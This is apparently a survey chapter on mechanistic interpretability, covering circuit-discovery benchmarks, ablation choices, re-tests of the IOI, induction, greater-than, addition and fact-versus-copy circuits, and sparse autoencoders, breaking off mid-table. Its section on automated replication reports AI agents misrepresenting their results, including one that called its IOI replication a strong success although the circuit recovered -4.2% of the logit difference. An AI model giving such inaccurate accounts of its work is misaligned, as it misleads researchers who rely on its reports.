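Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new algorithms on their own choice of tasks and settings. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them under the same conditions. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method supplies nine circuits per task, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and the benchmark combines their faithfulness into two scores:

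$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\quad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is zero when circuits of every size match the model exactly, so it suits researchers who want to explain the model's behaviour, mistakes included.

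The two goals require different circuits. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma 2 2B, so faithfulness differs from 1 by at least 2.2 on average. Its CMD of 0.04 on the same task must therefore come from different circuits. Choosing the edges with the highest positive scores gives better performance, while choosing by absolute value also keeps components that work against the right answer.

EAP-IG was the best method overall in the first round. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a second round, held as a competition later in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives CMD for selected methods and tasks. Lower is better, and a dash means no entry.

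| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Stable-sign selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

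The hybrid ensemble averages the edge scores of four methods. Stable-sign selection starts from EAP-IG, rescores the edges on resampled training data, drops any whose score changes sign, and then optimises the choice among the rest. The ensemble had the best CPR scores and stable-sign selection did especially well on CMD, but neither was a clear improvement everywhere. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, stable-sign selection did far worse than plain EAP. That test set has only 50 questions, so differences there are less certain than on IOI, which has 1,000.

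EAP-IG has an average CMD of 0.068 across all eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.075 for EAP, so integrated gradients add little on this measure. Scoring edges instead of nodes matters more. On the five Llama tasks, EAP-IG averages about 0.10, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists an average of 0.41 for an integrated-gradients method that scores nodes. A newer method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) only matches EAP and EAP-IG. The leading methods now score so close to zero on IOI that the benchmark hardly distinguishes them.

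These scores assess only how well a method locates a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that few benchmarks test the ability to explain what a circuit's components do, and proposes one that does.

### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. The median score was well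 over 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions, the method closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 93%, but averaging the two percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives lower scores on their data too.

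A circuit can also match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the per-prompt faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were generated by a compiler. The model computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. ACDC and two other algorithms had appeared to fail on this model because researchers had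 compared circuits found by resampling with a reference circuit based on zero ablation. With a matching reference, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The right ablation method depends on what the circuit is meant to explain, so faithfulness scores aren't arbitrary. For the IOI circuit, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if that can be taken for granted. But a score is hard to interpret without the full procedure, and each of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used a different procedure.

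### Formal tests of known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
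- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

Of the six circuits tested, the two from compiled transformers passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, passed the independence and minimality tests. The docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

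The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they do contain something important for the task, even if they include unnecessary edges and leave out some useful ones.

Failures on the equivalence and independence tests are more informative than passes. A circuit passes when there is no statistically significant departure from the ideal, which can also happen when there are too few prompts to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real departure.

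### Several circuits and several explanations

A circuit could be faithful, complete and minimal without being the only such circuit. The search is also unstable, since some edges' scores change sign between samples, and it is especially noisy for single prompts. Wu and Barez found that a 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small for the whole IOI dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits of the same size for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit for one prompt, but when they ran it on paraphrases of that prompt, it found small circuits that were faithful on the original.

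More data would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity when two heads do the same job, because a circuit with only one of them is as faithful as a circuit with only the other. A completeness test would rule out both circuits, but few researchers run one.

The explanation of a given circuit can also be ambiguous. For example, a component whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high is an AND gate if high means "true". If high means "false", the same component is an OR gate, because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The numbers inside the network don't determine which reading is right, though how other components use them may narrow it down.

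In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that this problem is general. Sun and Toneva (2026) summarise the result in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* as a many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms. It holds whether researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. A perfect score therefore supports one explanation only as far as researchers have ruled out the alternatives.

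Sun and Toneva suggest the easier question of whether two models share an explanation, whatever it may be. They alter the components outside each model's circuit to produce variants that should work the same way. If the two models share an explanation, one model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. On IOI, agreement averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method needs a correct circuit to start with, because otherwise the variants may not work the same way as the original model.

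### One circuit for two mechanisms

EAP and EAP-IG average each edge's score over all prompts before choosing a circuit. Averaging reduces noise but assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false.

They mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured faithfulness on new prompts from each task:

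| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit does not work on entity binding, nor the entity-binding circuit on addition, so the model apparently does the two tasks differently. The circuit found on the mixture of both tasks does as well as the addition circuit on addition and better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is mostly two circuits merged into one, which cannot be seen from its faithfulness score. Results were similar for other task pairs, models and scoring methods.

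Even a single task might involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its faithfulness on another variant was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

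| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. About three quarters of all pairs come from entity binding, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general.

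The noise estimate came from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't cover how the edges EAP-IG picks would vary with a different sample of training prompts. Unstable discovery might therefore explain some of the failures, but it is unlikely to explain the pattern for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit found on prompts about the first of eight items had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer and the overlap between the circuits' edges both decreased steadily as the positions got further apart.

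The remedy is to sort the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and their version works as follows:

1. Compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with similar patterns.
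4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster.

When the prompts came from a mixture of tasks, the algorithm produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task, although it had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the indirect object identification (IOI) clusters were close to useless on sequence completion, and circuits from the sequence completion clusters were close to useless on IOI. Random groups of prompts produced circuits that worked about equally well on both tasks, which again hid the difference between the tasks.

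The method was less reliable within a single task. For the seven pairs with no transfer, it put at least 87% of the prompts into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to give the algorithm the number of variants, because its automatic choice produced too many clusters. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and a person still has to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

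## Well-known circuits and how they fared when re-tested

A search algorithm returns a list of edges, but a person still has to work out what the components do. Researchers have done this in detail for only a few behaviours, so those behaviours are useful test cases. If these detailed explanations fail on new prompts or models, explanations of less-studied circuits probably will too.

### Induction heads

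An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, with each name a single token. Two heads in different layers together predict "Curie":

1. At the first "Curie", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds information about "Marie" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Marie", the induction head computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Marie". Because of step 1, the key at "Curie" fits it.
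3. The induction head attends to "Curie", copies it and raises its logit.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also proposed, more broadly, that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

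Their evidence came from 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. (A difference of 0.4 makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable, on a geometric average.) One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if step 2 has to read what an earlier layer wrote. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each key could include the previous token's key:

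$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change makes the previous-token head unnecessary, and one-layer models with it did acquire in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models and rated the evidence there as correlational. They noted that other mechanisms might form in the same period, since many would also require the model to learn to combine layers.

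Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the broader claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives ten worked examples and the model has to complete an eleventh. The rival candidates were function-vector heads, which two groups had described in 2023. The average output of these heads over many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms, can make a model do the task without useful examples. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples and set one head at a time to its average output for the task:

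$$\text{score} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head set to average}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

where $y$ is the right answer. Seven of the models had no head in the top 2% for both this score and induction, and the others had an overlap of 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads removes some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as much harm to few-shot accuracy as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did much more.

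The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the loss difference. In the larger models, induction heads affected it more than function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are selected for where they attend on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by evaluating the heads on tasks that were not used to select them. Induction heads may also matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy began to rise, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training, but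 no induction heads had earlier scored highly as function-vector heads. The matching-and-copying mechanism is well established, but the claim that it drives few-shot learning in larger trained models is not well established.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 attention heads of the IOI circuit into seven types. The table shows what each type does on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

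| Type of head | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
| Previous-token | "and" | Copies information about "John" from the position before |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "and" and signals the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Reads the signal and turns the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
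| Name-mover | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name-mover | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name-mover | Final "to" | Copies "Mary" mainly when the name-movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, taking corrupted activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from 0) directly raised the logit difference the most. To check that these heads copy names in general, they took the representation of a name after the first MLP and applied the head's value and output matrices, then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

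The circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, subject to the previous section's caveats about ablation methods and unnecessary edges. It explains only the attention heads. The analysis leaves every MLP intact, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are removed. The backup heads are an example of self-repair, which also makes it harder to tell when the list of heads is complete.

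The proposed algorithm gives no answer when the prompt also repeats "Mary". GPT-2 small can still solve such prompts, and *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit does better on them than the full model. This was a side effect of the ablation, which had kept the circuit's paths into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", so the circuit detected only John as repeated. Restoring ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's. All the original components were still in use, which supports the list of heads but not the three-step algorithm.

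Changing the object can matter even more. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small failed 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys" to someone else, but only 19 of 255 with other objects. The test counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so the model may often have failed by continuing with a word such as "the", even if it still preferred Mary to John. The IOI circuit explains the choice between two names, so it would not necessarily predict such failures.

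The heads also serve other tasks. In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about the colours of listed objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. The colour task made little use of the inhibition step, and when the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to supply it, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Correctly predicting how to improve performance on another task is stronger evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score, because the prediction could easily have failed.

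The circuit also survives fine-tuning on the same task. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs. The average logit difference rose to 11.56 after three epochs and 26.83 after 100. The original 26 heads accounted for about four fifths of the new circuit's logit difference after three epochs and nearly all of it after 100. The negative name-movers, which work against the right answer, also became stronger. Training instead on sentences that ended with the subject's name reversed the model's preference after five epochs, mainly by changing what the name-mover and negative name-mover heads did. Retraining on correct sentences restored the old mechanism. All of this training used IOI sentences or corrupted versions of them, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer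 turns a base model into a chat assistant.

Newer models may use more than one route to solve the IOI task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extracts a small subspace of activations that carries the IOI answer and removes it at the second occurrence of the subject, at the final position, or at both. If all the information passed from the subject's second occurrence to the final position, removing it at either should reduce the model to guessing. In GPT-2 small, removing it at the second occurrence alone lowered the AUC to 0.52, about the level of guessing. In the other five models, which included Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, this left an AUC of 0.76 to 0.88. Removing it at the final position left 0.72 to 0.97, and removing it at both left at most 0.55.

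Part of this redundancy depends on how much the researchers remove. With a larger subspace, removal at the second name was also sufficient in GPT-2 medium, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 large and Llama 3.1, no tested size was sufficient at one position alone, which is the best evidence for several routes. These results and the failures to transfer between variants of the task suggest treating the 2022 circuit as a good partial account of GPT-2 small rather than as the way language models do IOI. Its types of heads do recur in other models.

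### Across training, scale and random seeds

Results from GPT-2 small cover only one model at the end of training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in the Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens and found that individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion, while other heads took over and performance stayed stable.

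Path patching was used to test whether the algorithm had changed too, by measuring how much of the effect at each step went through the expected types of heads. At the output step, name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated tokens, accounted for more than 70% of the effect. The share was generally above 50% at the earlier steps. These shares stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed and were also high in models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

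Copy suppression helps with IOI in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small it lowers the right name's score. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues selected whichever heads passed the tests for a given role. Their result therefore shows that the roles persist, but a list of head numbers from one checkpoint can still be out of date at the next.

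Trott compared random seeds and found a similar pattern for previous-token heads, which appear at predictable times but in less predictable places. Curves showing how strongly the best head attended to the previous token had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and more strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't establish that they played the same part in each model's predictions.

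Both studies tested only models from the same family, trained on the same data, so the consistency they found may not extend to other families. Sun and Toneva found that IOI explanations agree within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but hardly at all between them.

### Comparing years

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small does the greater-than task. For "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they proposed that attention heads in the middle layers carry "32" to the final position, where the last few MLPs raise the probabilities of numbers above 32. To make corrupted prompts, they replaced the last two digits of the first year with "01", which makes almost any ending valid. The circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's performance, measured as the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones.

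Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for prices and for rising sequences of numbers. The model also predicted larger numbers where smaller ones were correct, as in "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". So the circuit seems to respond more to number patterns than to the meaning of the sentence.

The tests described in the previous section support the circuit's main components but not its exact boundaries. Chhabra and colleagues found that, like the IOI circuit, it grew stronger under fine-tuning and recovered after corrupted training. The account is weakest on how the MLPs perform the comparison, a problem that also arises in studies of addition.

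### Heuristics or a helix for addition

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In several models, including Llama 3 8B, they found that roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each relevant MLP layer were enough for most of the performance. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an operand in a certain range or a result with a certain last digit, and each raised the logits of answers that fit its pattern. For 37 + 45, one neuron might boost answers between 75 and 90 while another boosts answers that end in 2, which together single out 82. Ablating the neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy more than ablating others.

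Kantamneni and Tegmark offered a more unified account in 2025, based on GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation for a number $a$ is approximately a linear function of

$$\Big(a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big) \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where each value of $T$ adds its own sine and cosine. With one period, this traces out a helix as $a$ increases. To add two numbers, a model would have to add their angles, which is possible with identities such as

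$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi (a+b)}{T} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi b}{T}$$

For 37 + 45 and $T = 10$, the angles are 0.7 and 0.5 of a turn. They add up to 1.2 turns, or 0.2 after dropping the full turn, so the answer ends in 2. With $T = 100$, the angles add up to 0.82 of a turn, which gives the approximate size of the answer. Patching experiments showed that the fitted helix carries information the models use. The researchers did not establish how the MLPs combine the two helices, and the evidence was weaker in Llama than in GPT-J.

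The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the same neurons could fit both. One account describes the representation the neurons take as input, and the other describes when they activate. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(a+b-2)/10)$ and it activates only above 0.9. It would activate only for sums ending in 2, since sums ending in 1 or 3 give 0.81, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a last-digit heuristic. A neuron with the same threshold, a period of 100 and a peak at 80 would activate for sums from 73 to 87, which looks like a range heuristic.

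The two studies disagree mainly about whether these neurons form a single procedure for all sums or a patchwork of separately learned rules, and neither settles the question. With a patchwork, the model should make more errors on problems that few rules cover, whereas errors in a shared helix should affect all sums with the same angles. The helix also needs to be interpreted with caution, because Kumar and colleagues attributed most such shapes in their tests to related concepts. Attribution graphs for addition in Claude, covered in a later section, also separate the last digit from the approximate size.

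*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check sums mostly in different layers from those where they compute them. The models were tested on word problems with errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". To spot errors, they relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the numbers in a solution match. They computed the sum mainly in higher layers, too late for those heads to use it. Feeding activations from higher layers back into lower ones greatly improved error detection, which supports this explanation.

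### Known facts against copied text

A model given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues concluded in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome, and that the heads favouring "Apple" do so by suppressing "Google" rather than promoting "Apple". In GPT-2 small, multiplying the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to "Google" by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. Wang and colleagues had already called these two heads negative name-movers, which makes their suppressing role more credible.

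Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the original paper's experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The original dataset was supposed to contain only facts the models knew, but GPT-2 small answered just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly. After filtering the data properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. But the claim that factual information is stored at the position of the subject (such as "iPhone") did not hold in Pythia.

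Changing the prompt had large effects. The table shows how often GPT-2 small answered with the fact rather than the copied claim, excluding all other answers.

| Start of prompt | Unmodified model | Attention of both heads multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the second sentence was a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", so the model couldn't just repeat the first sentence. Changing the format this way worked about as well as modifying the heads. The 94.0% is also misleading because it leaves out about a third of the answers, which were neither the fact nor the copied claim once the heads were modified. Across all prompts, the share of factual answers rose from 49.8% to 63.5%.

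The result also depended on the topic. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the answer. On most other topics, the model still favored the copied claim after the change to the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar changes raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. The larger model may spread the mechanism over more heads, or the method of finding the heads, which reads logits directly from intermediate layers, may work less well on it. The re-tests support the suppression mechanism in GPT-2 small, but not the proposal that adjusting a few heads can make models more factual.

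### Running the code behind a paper

Dotsinski and colleagues found the dataset error because they ran the experiments themselves. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this kind of check with an AI agent that reads the paper, runs the code and tests the findings on new models or data. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. People had written ten of these, and AI agents had produced the other 20, half as replications of published work and half as answers to open questions.

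Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims matched the evidence. Human reviewers using the same checklists found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers missed. When it could not run the code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

These figures do not estimate how many interpretability findings are false, because one failed item was enough to put a project in the total, and the items ranged from missing significance tests to redundant code. The agent also ran three times, and a failure in any run counted. Some failures were more serious. One AI-written project attributed a behaviour to a circuit even though ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. Another computed its main metric on only the first 20 examples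 without disclosing this. One human-written project had published no code for two of its reported experiments.

An AI agent that tried to replicate the IOI circuit reported that its results strongly supported the published account. But its circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on conclusions it had memorised from the literature.

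*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) provides direct evidence that current models know this literature. It includes a description of the IOI circuit by GPT-5 that lists "canonical" heads from earlier publications. GPT-5 wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley, and says the S-inhibition heads lower John's logit, when their proposed role is to redirect the name-movers' attention. An agent may therefore name the right heads without having found them, and a fairer test would use a model or task with no published answer.

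## How sparse autoencoders turn activations into features

Circuits describe what heads and MLPs do, but a single head or neuron may help represent several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover those features from a model's activations. The method assumes that superposition occurs, which has been shown most clearly in very small networks.

### Five features in two dimensions

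In the best-known example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network compresses five numbers into two and then tries to rebuild the original five. Each number is the strength of one feature:

$$h = Wx \qquad\quad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If all five features are always active, the network stores only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

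ReLU lets a network store five features in two dimensions. If the feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others have −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU turns them into 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which removes all the interference. Longer direction vectors can make up for the drop from 1 to 0.69. A network without the ReLU can't remove interference this way, and it never stores more features than it has dimensions.

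The scheme fails when too many features are active together. With features 1 and 3 both at strength 1, the same calculation gives 0, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0. The output contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input.

The researchers chose the features in these experiments, but nobody knows a language model's features in advance. Researchers have to work out the features' directions from the activations.

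### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it receives. It computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\quad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a code $z$, which has one number for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. For GPT-2 small, the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 32,768 latents have about 25 million weights each.

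Training leaves the language model unchanged and needs no labels. It adjusts the SAE to minimise

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most of the code to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. An SAE could evade the penalty by making the numbers in the code tiny and the directions very long, so researchers either fix each direction's length at one or include the length in the penalty.

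Here is an invented example with four-dimensional activations and six latents. For simplicity, each latent uses the same vector in the encoder and decoder, and the decoder has no bias. The activation is $h = (3.8, 2, 1, 1)$.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
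| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | −2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | −2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Three latents are active, and the decoder adds up their contributions:

$$2.8\,(1,0,0,0) + 1.0\,(0,1,0,0) + 1.9\,(½,½,½,½) = (3.75,\ 1.95,\ 0.95,\ 0.95)$$

Each coordinate is off by 0.05, so the squared error is 0.01 and the loss is $0.01 + 5.7\lambda$. The biases correct for overlap between directions. The dot product of $h$ with latent 5's direction is 3.9, but about half of that comes from latents 1 and 2.

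There are more powerful algorithms than SAEs for extracting features from activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose SAEs partly because they scale to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method, like a powerful probe, could recover features that the language model can't access. An SAE is built like one of the model's MLP layers, so it should be roughly as able as that layer to separate overlapping features.

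### Choosing which latents stay active

The L1 penalty makes latent values smaller than accurate reconstruction requires. Suppose one latent rebuilds an activation perfectly. Lowering its value by $\delta$ reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$ and adds only $\delta^2$ to the squared error, so the loss is lowest when the value is too small by $\lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active latents more directly.

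| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps only the $k$ largest values for each token |
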